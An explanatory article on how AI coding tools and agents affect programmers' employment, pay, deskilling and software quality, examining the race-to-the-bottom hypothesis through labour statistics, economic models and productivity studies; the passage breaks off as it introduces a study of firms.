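# What automating programming does to jobs, pay, skills and software quality

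## What do programmers do, and which part of it is being automated?

Computer programming is the work of writing instructions for a computer. For decades people did this by hand, in languages such as Python, Java and C++. In the 2020s large language models (AI systems that learn to produce text, including code, from very large collections of it) took over more and more of the writing, and at some companies they now do nearly all of it. People disagree about how this affects programmers and software. The most pessimistic common view is the race-to-the-bottom hypothesis, which holds that cheaper code leads to near-identical products, lower pay and worse software. The effects depend largely on how much of a programmer's job was writing code.

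### From request to release

Suppose a hotel-booking website wants to let guests change the dates of a stay without phoning. Somebody first has to find out what the guests need and what the hotels will allow, such as whether a guest may move a discounted booking and who pays if the new dates cost more. The answers go into a specification, a description of what the software must do. A developer then works out how the feature fits into the existing system, including which records change, how the change reaches the payment system, and what stops one guest from altering another's booking. *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' official description of these jobs, lists this analysis and design first among a developer's duties.

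The programmer writes the code only after this, saving each finished piece as a commit, a labelled set of changes that colleagues can inspect or undo. When the feature is complete, the programmer opens a pull request, a proposal to add those commits to the main version of the program. A colleague reviews the changes, asks about anything odd, and approves the request or sends it back. Automatic tests check, for instance, that nobody can move a stay to a night when the hotel is full, and human testers may try the feature by hand. The team then releases the feature to the public and maintains it for as long as the software lasts. For example, the payment company may change its system, or a guest may find that the feature fails on 29 February, and somebody then has to alter code that a colleague wrote years earlier.

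Routine programming means writing code to a specification that is already clear. In the hotel example, it includes the coding step, much of the test writing (once someone has decided what to test) and the simpler repairs during maintenance. It doesn't include settling the refund rules, designing the system, reviewing the change or deciding to release it. The boundary is blurry in practice, because a programmer halfway through the code may notice that nobody said what happens to a breakfast the guest has already paid for, and is then writing the specification as well as the code.

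### Three generations of tools

The earliest widely used AI tools for programmers worked like the autocomplete on a phone. The programmer typed the start of a function (a self-contained unit of code), a tool such as GitHub Copilot proposed the rest, and the programmer accepted the proposal or kept typing. With chatbots, the programmer could also describe the function in a sentence and copy the answer into the editor. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of how it uses its Claude models in its own work, dates this copying stage to 2023–2025. Autocomplete and chatbots are both coding assistants, because a person handles every piece of code before it enters the program.

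A coding agent has access to the project's files and can act on them. In the second generation, the agent works alongside the developer. It edits several files, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again, while the developer watches and corrects it. Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025. The third generation works alone for long stretches. A developer hands over a task and comes back to a finished pull request, and the agent may have passed parts of the job to other agents. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny as saying he had shipped 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before, all written entirely by Claude.

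The research organisation METR tracks this progress by the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. According to figures Anthropic cites, the best Claude model of March 2024 could handle tasks of about four minutes. A year later the figure was an hour and a half, and a year after that it was twelve hours. A model that reaches twelve hours still fails at about half the tasks of that length, so someone or something has to catch the failures.

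Automation is also reaching the work of checking code. Anthropic reports that human review became a bottleneck once agents began to produce more code than its engineers could comfortably read. It responded by automating part of the review, and a Claude reviewer now checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Claude Ship* (2026) describes a product now on sale, reported in late November, whose agents review, fix and approve pull requests under policies that the customer's team sets.

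Automation has also begun to move towards specifying what software should do. Anthropic sorts its engineers' requests to Claude by difficulty. In the hardest class, the problem has no clear specification and the engineer does not know what the answer looks like. Claude's success rate on these problems reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the results, which is a reason to trust the trend more than the rate itself. Anthropic still finds large gaps between Claude and skilled people in choosing which goals to pursue.

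### How much of the code AI writes

The most recent company figure comes from Anthropic, which said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that Claude made over 90 per cent of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026), in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写*. In October, the French trade journalist Ducellier (2026) cited the same 90 per cent figure from the listing document in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits.

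Such percentages depend on which code is counted. Anthropic reported in June that the figure for May 2026 was over 80 per cent, when its executives were already saying 90 per cent or more in public. The executives were including scripts and experimental code. The lower figure counted only lines that went into the production codebase and that the company could trace to Claude. It was probably too low, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. Both figures count a line of boilerplate the same as a line that took an afternoon's thought.

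Google's figures are lower but have also risen. Google (2024) reported that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, the share was 50 per cent in the autumn of 2025, and the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put it at 75 per cent in April 2026.

Anthropic and Google both sell AI coding tools, so evidence from outside such companies is useful. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to distinguish AI-written code from human code. They started with Python functions that people had written, most of them in 2018, before capable models existed. One language model described each function in English and a second wrote a new function from the description, which gave the researchers matched pairs of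 human and AI code for training. They then ran the classifier on 31 million functions from public projects on GitHub, a site that hosts much of the world's software. They estimate that by December 2024 AI wrote 30.1 per cent of the Python functions that American contributors published, compared with 24.3 per cent in Germany and 11.7 per cent in China. The American figure is close to what Google was reporting about itself at the time, which makes the company numbers easier to believe.

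There is less outside evidence for 2026. Amplifying (2026), a research group that counts the markers coding agents leave on their work, found Claude Code's marker on 18 per cent of the 600 most recent public pull requests in a sample from August. That is a minimum for one product, because some teams compress a pull request into a single commit when they accept it, which strips the marker, and developers can paste in AI-written code that never carried one. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports a survey by the software company Sonar of 1,149 people who write code or manage those who do. On average, they estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 per cent of the code they contributed in 2025. "Significantly assisted" is a looser test than "wrote", and people are not very good at estimating such things. EconoTimes notes that nobody has measured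 the share for the industry as a whole. It is probably well below Anthropic's 90 per cent.

An AI can also write 90 per cent of the code without doing 90 per cent of the work. In September 2026, the same month as the 90 per cent figure, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The two percentages measure different things, so one cannot simply be subtracted from the other. But the gap is consistent with the hotel example, where most of the decisions come before or after the typing.

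### Two occupations in the statistics

US statistics separate computer programmers from software developers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* describes people who turn the designs of developers and engineers into instructions that a computer can follow. The Bureau classes as software developers those who analyse what users need, design the system and plan how its pieces fit together. On paper, programmers do the routine work, while developers do the work that requires judgement.

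The Bureau counted 121,200 jobs for computer programmers in 2024 and about 1.7 million for software developers in 2025, or roughly fourteen developers to each programmer. With so few programmers to carry out their designs, most developers must write code themselves. The Bureau acknowledges this only in part. Its job descriptions say that some developers write code instead of instructing programmers, and that the duties of the two occupations overlap in some businesses.

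In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), Leland Crane and Paul Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, had trouble deciding which occupations to count as "coders". They started from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks of each occupation and rates the importance of skills, including programming, from 1 to 5. Computer programmers score 4.75 for programming. Software developers have no official score, and when Crane and Soto estimated one from the task list it came out fairly low, because the listed tasks include designing software and meeting clients. They overrode the estimate, arguing from workers' own descriptions of their duties that people who call themselves software developers or engineers are hands-on coders. Their final group also includes web developers, database administrators and several smaller occupations, and makes up about 3.7 per cent of US employment.

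The division between the occupations also varies by survey. In the household survey that Crane and Soto use, there were fewer than five software developers for each computer programmer in 2022, compared with fourteen in the Bureau's figures. The figures are from different years, which may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that people with the same duties can be given different job titles, depending on who describes the job.

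The apparent effect of automation therefore depends on which category is used. The Bureau expects the small occupation of "computer programmers" to shrink, partly because of automation, and the large occupation of "software developers" to grow. Neither category isolates routine programming, since most of the people who do it are counted as developers. Changes in job titles can also distort the counts. If a company's programmers leave the writing of code to agents and spend their time on design and review, the company may start to call them developers, and the count of programmers falls although nobody has lost a job. The counts could also miss automation that has happened, if routine work disappears from the developer category but the total holds steady because other work has grown to replace it.

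### Displacement, deskilling and exposure

Displacement is a fall in demand for workers because machines do tasks that the workers used to do. It can lead to layoffs, but it can also lead employers to hire fewer people, as when a team that would have recruited two graduates buys agent subscriptions instead. Counts of people who lost their jobs don't include those graduates.

Deskilling has two senses, which writers on automation often confuse. A job is deskilled when it comes to require less skill, so an employer can fill it with someone who has less training. A person is deskilled when they lose an ability through disuse or never acquire it. A job can come to require more skill even as the person doing it loses skill. For example, reviewing a thousand lines of code from an agent may demand more expertise than writing a hundred, while giving the reviewer less and less of the practice that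 builds expertise. Fortune reported that an OpenAI researcher who posts under the name Roon told his followers he no longer writes any code. His statement shows how quickly the practice can stop, but it isn't by itself evidence of deskilling in either sense.

To find displacement, economists need to know which workers AI could affect. They use exposure scores, which estimate how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or is already doing. The two main American scores both start from the task lists in O*NET but measure exposure differently. Eloundou and colleagues (2024) used the language model GPT-4 to rate how far AI could help with each occupation's activities, and found that its ratings largely matched those of human raters. The Anthropic Economic Index, first released in February 2025, is instead based on what people use AI for. A copy of Claude reads users' requests, in a way meant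 to protect their privacy, and matches each to the O*NET task it most resembles. An occupation scores high if many requests match its tasks.

Each method has weaknesses. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so it contained little about the technology whose reach the model was rating. The usage index leaves out business customers and anything people have not yet thought to do with AI, and it covers only one company's product. Usage differs widely between products. Computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 3.4 per cent of US workers, account for over a third of the requests to Claude, nearly all of them about programming. A separate analysis of ChatGPT, which Crane and Soto cite, put programming at only 4.2 per cent of prompts.

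Crane and Soto compared the two scores by taking the most exposed occupations on each, enough to cover about a fifth of private employment. Occupations in the top group on both scores employ 10.0 per cent of workers, those in it only on GPT-4's judgements employ 9.9 per cent, and those in it only on usage employ 8.8 per cent. The overlap would be about 4 per cent if the scores were unrelated, so they are related, but about half of the workers in each top group are not in the other. An effect found with one score may therefore not appear with the other.

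The scores agree on coders. The top group includes 99.5 per cent of coder employment based on GPT-4's judgements and 98.2 per cent based on usage, compared with 17 to 18 per cent of other employment. The usage figure is slightly circular, as Crane and Soto acknowledge, because the usage data helped persuade them to study coders. The GPT-4 figure is more independent. It seems safe to treat programming as one of the occupations most open to AI on either score.

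Coders make up only about a fifth of the group these scores rate as most exposed, so a study's results for "the most exposed occupations" mostly reflect other workers and may not hold for programmers. High exposure also doesn't necessarily mean job losses. If a tool lets one coder do the work of two, employers may, as Crane and Soto point out, want fewer coders or more of them, depending on how much more software customers buy once it is cheaper.

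## What exactly is the race-to-the-bottom hypothesis?

The race-to-the-bottom hypothesis is a chain of five claims:

1. AI makes code cheaper to produce.
2. Because building a product costs less, more producers enter the market, and most of them offer something close to what already exists.
3. The producers compete on price, so prices fall.
4. With less money coming in for each product, employers pay programmers less or hire fewer of them.
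5. Quality falls as well, because buyers cannot see it or will not pay for it.

Any of these steps can fail. For example, code can become cheap without software becoming much cheaper. If writing code makes up 30 per cent of the cost of the hotel's booking system, free code would cut that cost by at most 30 per cent. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) lists the other costs of building software instead of buying it: checking that the program works, moving data over, hosting and maintaining the program, and bearing the loss when something fails. More capable agents may lower the cost of writing the code, but the paper leaves open whether they also lower these other costs.

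Making software cheap to build does not necessarily bring in new producers either. If a company has an agent write a screen recorder for the company's own use, a vendor loses a sale, but no new competitor enters the market.

Falling prices need not lower pay. American consumer software prices fell for decades before AI wrote much code, and programmers' pay rose strongly for much of that time. The Federal Reserve (2026) attributes the price decline partly to the move from disks to downloads, outsourcing to low-cost countries, and competition from ad-funded web services.

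Recent prices do not fit the hypothesis well. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Commodity* (2026), which tracks what American producers charge, shows application software rising from 109.0 in November 2025 to 119.2 in March 2026. The index was 100 in June 2009, so it rose more in those four months than in the previous sixteen years. The Bureau's *Producer Price Index by Industry* (2026) shows software publishers' prices rising 1.7 per cent between January and May 2026. Vendors may have been charging for new AI features, and a few months are too short to show a trend. Still, prices rose while agents were already writing most of the code at some companies.

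### The arithmetic of jobs and pay

A short formula shows when higher productivity costs jobs. Suppose each programmer produces A units of software a year and earns a wage w. If programmers are the only cost, and competition keeps the price down to cost, a unit sells for w/A. How much customers buy at that price depends on the elasticity of demand, e, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. If e is the same at every price, customers buy k × (w/A)^(−e) units, where k stands for the size of the market. Dividing by A gives the number of programmers needed to produce them:

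employment = k × w^(−e) × A^(e−1)

Higher productivity (A) affects the number of programmers employed in two opposite ways. Each unit of software takes fewer programmers to produce, but its price also falls, so customers buy more. The first effect is larger if the price elasticity of demand (e) is below 1, and the second is larger if it is above 1.

If productivity rises by 50 per cent and the wage stays fixed, the price falls by a third and employers adjust the number of programmers. If the number of programmers is fixed instead, perhaps because training takes years and few people leave the occupation, the same people produce 50 per cent more. The price then has to fall until customers buy all of it, and the wage adjusts in proportion to A^(1−1/e).

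| Elasticity (e) | Units sold, wage fixed | Jobs, wage fixed | Price, jobs fixed | Pay, jobs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +22% | −18% | −56% | −33% |
| 1 | +50% | no change | −33% | no change |
| 2 | +125% | +50% | −18% | +22% |

Real labour markets fall somewhere between the two cases, so a change in demand usually shows up partly in jobs and partly in pay.

Optimists about programming jobs in effect assume that e is above 1. They often cite the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that using coal more efficiently could increase the total amount burned. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) points out that whether software demand is that responsive in the long run is an empirical question. Productivity figures alone cannot answer it.

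### What the formula leaves out

The formula's largest omission is work that AI does without human labour. In the formula, every extra unit of software needs some programmer's time. Suppose 100 programmers used to make 100 units, productivity rises by 50 per cent and e is 2. Customers now want 225 units, which would take 150 programmers. But if agents produce 40 per cent of those units alone, at the same price, people make only 135 units, which takes 90 programmers, so employment falls by a tenth even though demand has more than doubled. In this example, employment falls if agents make more than a third of the output alone.

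*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) states more generally that cheaper output raises demand for workers only if customers buy much more when prices fall and technology is a poor substitute for the workers. People who make the Jevons argument usually mention only the first condition.

The formula also assumes that producers pass on the whole saving. If they keep it as profit, the price doesn't fall, customers buy no more than before, and a 50 per cent productivity gain removes a third of the jobs however elastic demand is. This is a problem for the race-to-the-bottom hypothesis, under which falling prices threaten programmers, because falling prices protect their jobs when demand is elastic.

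Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, divide a firm's programmers by role and seniority. The labour the firm needs from each group equals the total volume of software work, times the group's share of that work, divided by the group's productivity. A coding assistant can change all three, and employment data show only the net result. The firm may take on more projects, which increases the total. Senior engineers may use the assistant for work they used to give to juniors, which shrinks the juniors' share even if the total grows. Time spent checking and repairing AI-written code lowers productivity, so the firm needs more people for the same amount of work.

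Raymond and Dillon caution that a firm that adopts AI may expand by taking customers from a competitor, which then hires fewer people. Adding up the gains at firms that adopt AI would then overstate the gain to programmers as a whole.

### When new products only take customers from old ones

Suppose customers spend 1 million a year on simple invoicing programs. The programs are much the same, each gets an equal share of the money, and serving another customer costs nothing. Building a program and keeping it current costs 100,000 a year, so producers enter until there are ten, each earning just enough to cover that cost. Then AI cuts the cost to 10,000, and producers keep entering until there are 100. Producers still spend 1 million in total, because the extra programs use up the whole saving. One program could serve everybody, so 990,000 now goes on duplicates, up from 900,000.

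Economists worked out the reason long before AI. In the model in *Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986), firms first decide whether to pay a fixed set-up cost and then compete. A firm enters if its revenue will cover its costs. But some of that revenue comes from customers who would otherwise have bought from an existing firm, and society gains little from this switching, which is called business stealing. Mankiw and Whinston prove that too many firms tend to enter if the products are identical, each new firm reduces the sales of the others, and the price stays above the cost of serving one more customer. In one of their examples, 7 firms enter when the best number is 3, and in a larger market 26 enter when the best number is 8.

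*The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (Catovic, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI-built products, whose producers compete for users' limited attention. In its illustrative example, cutting the cost of building from 10 to 1 raises the number of producers from 900 to 9,900 and reduces the attention each one gets by nine tenths. Average profit is zero before and after because the model assumes that producers keep entering until there is nothing left to gain, so the result is not evidence that real producers earn nothing.

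The invoicing example works only if the hundred producers do not undercut one another. Serving one more customer costs almost nothing, so a price war could push the price towards zero, and most producers would never recover even the 10,000. Anyone who foresaw this would stay out. Mankiw and Whinston show that the waste from excess entry disappears as set-up costs approach zero, provided that the price approaches the cost of serving one more customer as the number of firms grows. The hypothesis therefore cannot easily predict both a large number of copies and a collapse in prices, because most producers need revenue to cover their costs. The exceptions are hobbyists and companies that give software away to sell something else.

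Programmers aren't necessarily worse off in this example, either. The million spent on building still goes to whoever builds the software, so programmers as a group earn as much as before unless AI providers take a larger share.

Real products also differ, and variety can make up for duplication. A new invoicing program for plumbers may be worth far more to some plumbers than they pay. The producer doesn't collect that extra value and so ignores it when deciding whether to enter. Mankiw and Whinston find that this effect can outweigh business stealing, in which case too few firms enter, but theory alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

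Business stealing can be measured, however. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* was one of the first attempts, and used data from 135 American metropolitan areas to estimate how listening and revenue change with the number of stations. A new station adds something if people listen more in total, but it is mostly stealing business if its audience comes from other stations. The same comparison could be made for apps by measuring total use instead of listening.

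### Why quality might fall

Some buyers can see that a cheap program is worse and choose it anyway. The lower quality may suit them but harm other people, such as hotel guests whose card details leak. Other buyers cannot tell good software from bad, and then the market can fail.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the classic account; a "lemon" is American slang for a bad car. Suppose used cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly across that range, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car could then be sold at a price that benefits both sides. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all of them must sell at one price. At $1,000, only the owners of cars worth less than that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000 for it. If the price drops to $750, owners of cars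 worth more than that stop selling, and the average value falls again. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars are sold.

Software buyers can face the same problem. A hotel can try out the screens of a booking system, but it can't easily check whether one guest could alter another's booking. Vendors can't charge extra for careful security work that customers don't notice, so they will be tempted to skip it. AI may make this worse by making it easier to produce a polished interface, which used to be some evidence that a competent team had built the product.

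But Akerlof's result depends on sellers knowing more than buyers, and a vendor whose agents wrote the code may not know how good it is either. In his model, when both sides are equally ignorant, trade continues at a price that reflects average quality, and good products stay on sale. The vendor still has little reason to pay for quality that no buyer can see, so quality could decline without the market collapsing.

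Akerlof also described the remedies. A guarantee moves the risk from buyer to seller. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by not buying again, and licensing keeps out people who fail to meet a standard. Software has versions of all of these, including service guarantees, published reviews, and the checks app stores make before listing a product. Monthly subscriptions help too, because a customer who finds faults can cancel. But Akerlof noted that the institutions buyers trust can become powerful. If customers buy only from brands they know, quality may hold up, but most of the new producers in the hypothesis will never find customers.

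### Old code as a competitor

A programmer's output differs from a barber's in that it can last for decades. Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2015), in *Robots Are Us*, built a model of the whole economy around this fact. In their model, automated production uses machines and code, and coders can also work in personal services, which stand for everything that resists automation. The amount of useful code changes as follows:

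code now = δ × code in the last period + z × number of coders

Here δ is the share of old code that is still useful, and z is how much each coder writes. If δ is 0, all code expires each period, and coders must write 100 new units each period to keep a stock of 100. If δ is 0.7, they need to write only 30.

When code starts to last longer, coders benefit at first, because what they write will earn money for years. Then old code piles up, each new piece adds less, and eventually the economy needs coders only to replace code that wears out. In the main simulation, where the code-retention rate δ rises from 0 to 0.7, workers' pay rises by 7.6 per cent and later falls to 24.8 per cent below where it began. Pay falls this far partly because workers in the model save out of their wages, so lower pay eventually leaves the economy with fewer machines. With a much higher saving rate, pay ends only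 2.2 per cent lower and later generations are better off overall. A period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so these changes happen over decades.

A rise in z, by contrast, makes everybody in the model better off, because it raises the productivity of living coders and not the usefulness of code left by earlier ones. AI probably raises both z and δ to some extent. An assistant that helps a programmer write faster raises z. An agent that keeps a twenty-year-old payroll system running raises δ, and a language model that has learned from decades of old code arguably does too, because it can reproduce that code on request. If AI-written code is poor and soon needs replacing, δ falls, and coders have more replacement work to do. The race-to-the-bottom hypothesis predicts both bad software and a shortage of work for programmers, which are hard to reconcile in this model.

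The effect on pay also depends on who owns the code. In one version of the model, every firm may freely use code one period after somebody writes it. When code becomes more durable, the number of firms ends up 43 per cent higher and coders' pay 23 per cent lower, which looks a lot like a race to the bottom. In another version, coders can sell the rights to their code and only one firm can use each piece at a time. More durable code then leads to 11 per cent fewer firms and 6.5 per cent higher pay for coders. Agents that can cheaply reproduce what a competitor's program does would move the economy closer to the first version. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) models a related threat to the people who maintain freely shared code.

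The historical evidence for the model is mixed. Benzell and colleagues report that workers' share of American income fell by about five to six percentage points between 1975 and 2014. This fits the model, but other theories explain it too. The model also implies higher interest rates in its pessimistic cases, whereas real rates had fallen since the mid-1980s.

### Pay, productivity and judgement

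Programmers have made a simpler argument on programming forums. Someone working with an agent may finish two or three times as much as before for the same salary, because employers pay the going rate for a programmer rather than the value of what each one produces. If AI lets more people write working code, the supply of programmers grows and the going rate falls. Companies also tend to do their most valuable projects first. Suppose an hour of work used to produce one feature worth $100. With AI it produces two, but the most valuable features have already been built and these are worth $40 each, so the hour is now worth $80. These figures imply an elasticity of demand of about 0.76, so the argument matches the earlier formula when demand responds weakly to price.

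The strength of the argument depends on how quickly companies find new work worth doing. The list of useful projects hardly changes within a few months, but over several years cheaper development may make many ideas worthwhile that nobody bothered to cost before. Pay that lags behind productivity also does not necessarily mean programmers are worse off. In the table above, with the number of jobs fixed and an elasticity of 2, productivity rises by 50 per cent and pay by 22 per cent, so those programmers are better off. Pay would rise as much as productivity only if customers bought any amount of extra software without a price cut.

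The programmer and author Kent Beck accepts much of the hypothesis but draws a different conclusion about pay. He expects cheap code to flood the market and most of it to be terrible. He compares this with publishing, which became almost free and produced a lot of mostly bad material, along with some that was revolutionary. He also expects the gap between commodity code and carefully made software to widen, with little left in between. In his view, writing code will become a basic skill like typing, and the scarce abilities will be knowing what to build and how the pieces fit together.

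The economics behind this is sound. When one ingredient of a product becomes cheap, demand usually rises for the still-scarce ingredients that go with it. But Beck's argument doesn't establish how many programmers will be able to earn a living from judgement. It is consistent with a few well-paid architects and many unemployed coders. It also assumes that AI will remain weak at judgement, which is less certain than it was, because Claude's success rate has been rising on Anthropic's problems that lack a clear specification.

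### What would confirm or refute each link

Timing alone is weak evidence for any of the links. Technical hiring at the large firms that Raymond and Dillon studied began to fall in March 2022, ten months before the business version of GitHub Copilot went on sale. Useful tests therefore compare firms, jobs or products that AI affects to different degrees.

| Link | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
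|---|---|---|
| Code gets cheaper | The full cost of a working, maintained product falls | Checking, repairs and AI fees absorb the saving |
| More producers enter with similar products | New products multiply and take their users from existing ones | Total use grows, or new products meet needs that had no software |
| Prices fall | Customers pay less for the same functions, above all where many producers have entered | Prices hold steady or rise despite new competition |
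| Pay or employment falls | Programmers lose ground to comparable workers, most of all in the tasks that AI does best | Extra demand for software raises hiring or pay even where AI use is heaviest |
| Quality falls because buyers cannot see it or will not pay for it | Products in use have more faults and security holes, and careful vendors cannot charge more | Fault rates hold steady or fall, or buyers pay extra for a good record |

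## How much more software does AI produce, and does anyone use it?

Programmers who use AI write far more code than before but finish only somewhat more software. Researchers have so far found no rise in the total use of newly released apps. The difference matters for the race-to-the-bottom hypothesis because code competes for customers only when it reaches them in a working product.

### The early trials

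Some of the first good evidence came from three field experiments on autocomplete. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues found that it raised software developers' productivity by roughly 26 per cent.

METR got the opposite result in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects, who listed 246 tasks they already wanted to do. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), although they had expected it to save time.

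In February 2026, METR (2026) concluded from a second trial that developers were probably gaining more from AI than the first trial had suggested. Fifty-seven developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18 per cent less time and the new recruits took 4 per cent less, though both confidence intervals include a small slowdown.

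METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks on which METR didn't allow it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and its estimates are probably too low. The second trial weakens the case that AI slows experienced developers down, but it doesn't reliably measure how much AI speeds them up.

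Other methods give larger numbers. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how badly the developers in the first trial had judged their own speed. In a separate analysis, METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 records of seven staff members' work with Claude Code and estimate how long each task would have taken by hand. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13, which the analyst treats as a soft upper limit on the true gain. The method can overstate the gain partly because people give agents jobs they would never have done themselves. If an agent builds a chart that would have taken a day by hand, the method counts most of a day as saved, even if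 nobody would have spent a day on it.

### From lines of code to releases

Faster work on single tasks doesn't necessarily lead to more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines how much of the gain carries over, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It combines public records of what the developers produced with data from Microsoft, GitHub's owner, on which AI tools they used. The study covers all three generations of tools: autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents.

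Demirer and colleagues used a matched event study because developers often pick up a new tool just as a busy period begins, which would make a simple before-and-after comparison exaggerate the tool's effect. They paired each adopter with a developer who opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier and had been about as active over the preceding 12 weeks. They went back a year because many developers with no public sign of AI use may have been using it privately. They then compared how the output of the two developers in each pair changed. The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

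| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | about 17 times as many |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | about +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not estimated | about +30% |

A release is a version of a program packaged for other people to use. The last column adds up the effects of the three generations, although different people adopted each one. For commits, the running total is about 40 per cent with autocomplete, 140 per cent with interactive agents added and 180 per cent with all three. The 30 per cent for releases includes no separate effect for autonomous agents, because they can't publish a release on their own.

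The headline figures are averages of each developer's percentage change, and developers who had been less active gained more. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217 per cent in the least active quarter of developers and by 62 per cent in the most active. Total output therefore grows by less than the average. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 per cent, but together they produce only 11 per cent more.

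Some of the measured gain may also come from developers' enthusiasm when they adopt a tool. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro had no lasting effect on commits, while adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was associated with a lasting rise of 23 per cent. Docker may make developers more productive, but even if the whole 23 per cent were bias, most of the 109 per cent gain for interactive agents would remain.

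The release figure is the least certain in the table. It covers only developers who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, because the method needs a baseline, so it leaves out anyone who released a first program with an agent's help. Releases rose by 29 per cent among people who adopted Claude Code, but hardly at all among those who adopted OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's interactive agent, though with wide margins of error. Each release may also contain more new features than it used to, which a count of releases doesn't show.

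Still, these problems can't easily explain a gap as wide as the one between 17 times the code and 1.3 times the releases. Part of the gap exists because agents tend to write wordier code than people do, but that can't explain why the gain shrinks again between commits and releases.

### The weak-link model

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a weak-link model, in which each stage of production needs the output of the stage before it and some human effort. In the hotel example, an agent might write the date-change feature in an hour instead of a week. But if the people who specify, review and release features have no more time than before, most of the extra code waits for them.

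The model has six stages: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Let G be the factor by which output grows at one stage. If human effort at the next stage stays the same, output there grows by

G(next) = [θ × G^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ (theta) measures how heavily the next stage relies on what it receives rather than on new human effort. The other parameter, σ (sigma), is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 0.25 and one input becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to the other, a producer who wants the same output will increase the ratio of the cheaper input to the other by only about 0.25 per cent. If σ is zero, the inputs are used in fixed proportions, like cars and steering wheels. σ is different from the elasticity of demand.

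Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at about 0.25 and θ at about 0.75, which makes ρ equal to −3. If the amount of code doubles, the next stage produces only about 43 per cent more, because (0.75 × 2^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3) is about 1.43. The gain shrinks in the same way at every later stage.

| Increase in code | Output one stage later | Releases, five stages later |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | +43% | +8% |
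| 10 times | +59% | +9% |
| Unlimited | +59% | +9% |

With these values, even unlimited free code raises releases by only 9 per cent, because the people at the later stages then limit how much can be released. If σ were 1, doubling the code would raise output at the next stage by 68 per cent, and output there could grow without limit as the amount of code increased.

The estimate of 0.25 for σ is weaker evidence than it may sound. Demirer and colleagues chose σ and θ to reproduce how quickly the gains from autocomplete shrank over five stages, and assumed both are the same at every stage. They call the model highly stylised and do not claim to have identified the real production process. The ceiling is also sensitive to σ. If σ were 0.5, unlimited code would quadruple output at the next stage. The formula also holds human effort at the later stages fixed, but programmers who spend less time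 writing code can spend more time reviewing it.

Agents have done better than the formula predicts. If interactive agents only wrote code, their 741 per cent increase in lines should have produced about 58 per cent more files and 9 per cent more releases. Files actually increased by 187 per cent and releases by 20 per cent. Demirer and colleagues infer that agents also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer, and they expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes over more of those stages. The 9 per cent ceiling is for tools that only write code, so it would not apply to a company that also let agents review and approve pull requests.

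### What happens inside companies

Public GitHub projects include relatively little of the software that companies build for sale or for their own use. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied how companies develop software, using data from Jellyfish, whose product tracks what engineering teams do. The data cover 718 firms, about 700,000 workers and 300 million events, including code changes, completed tasks and calendar meetings, between January 2021 and March 2026.

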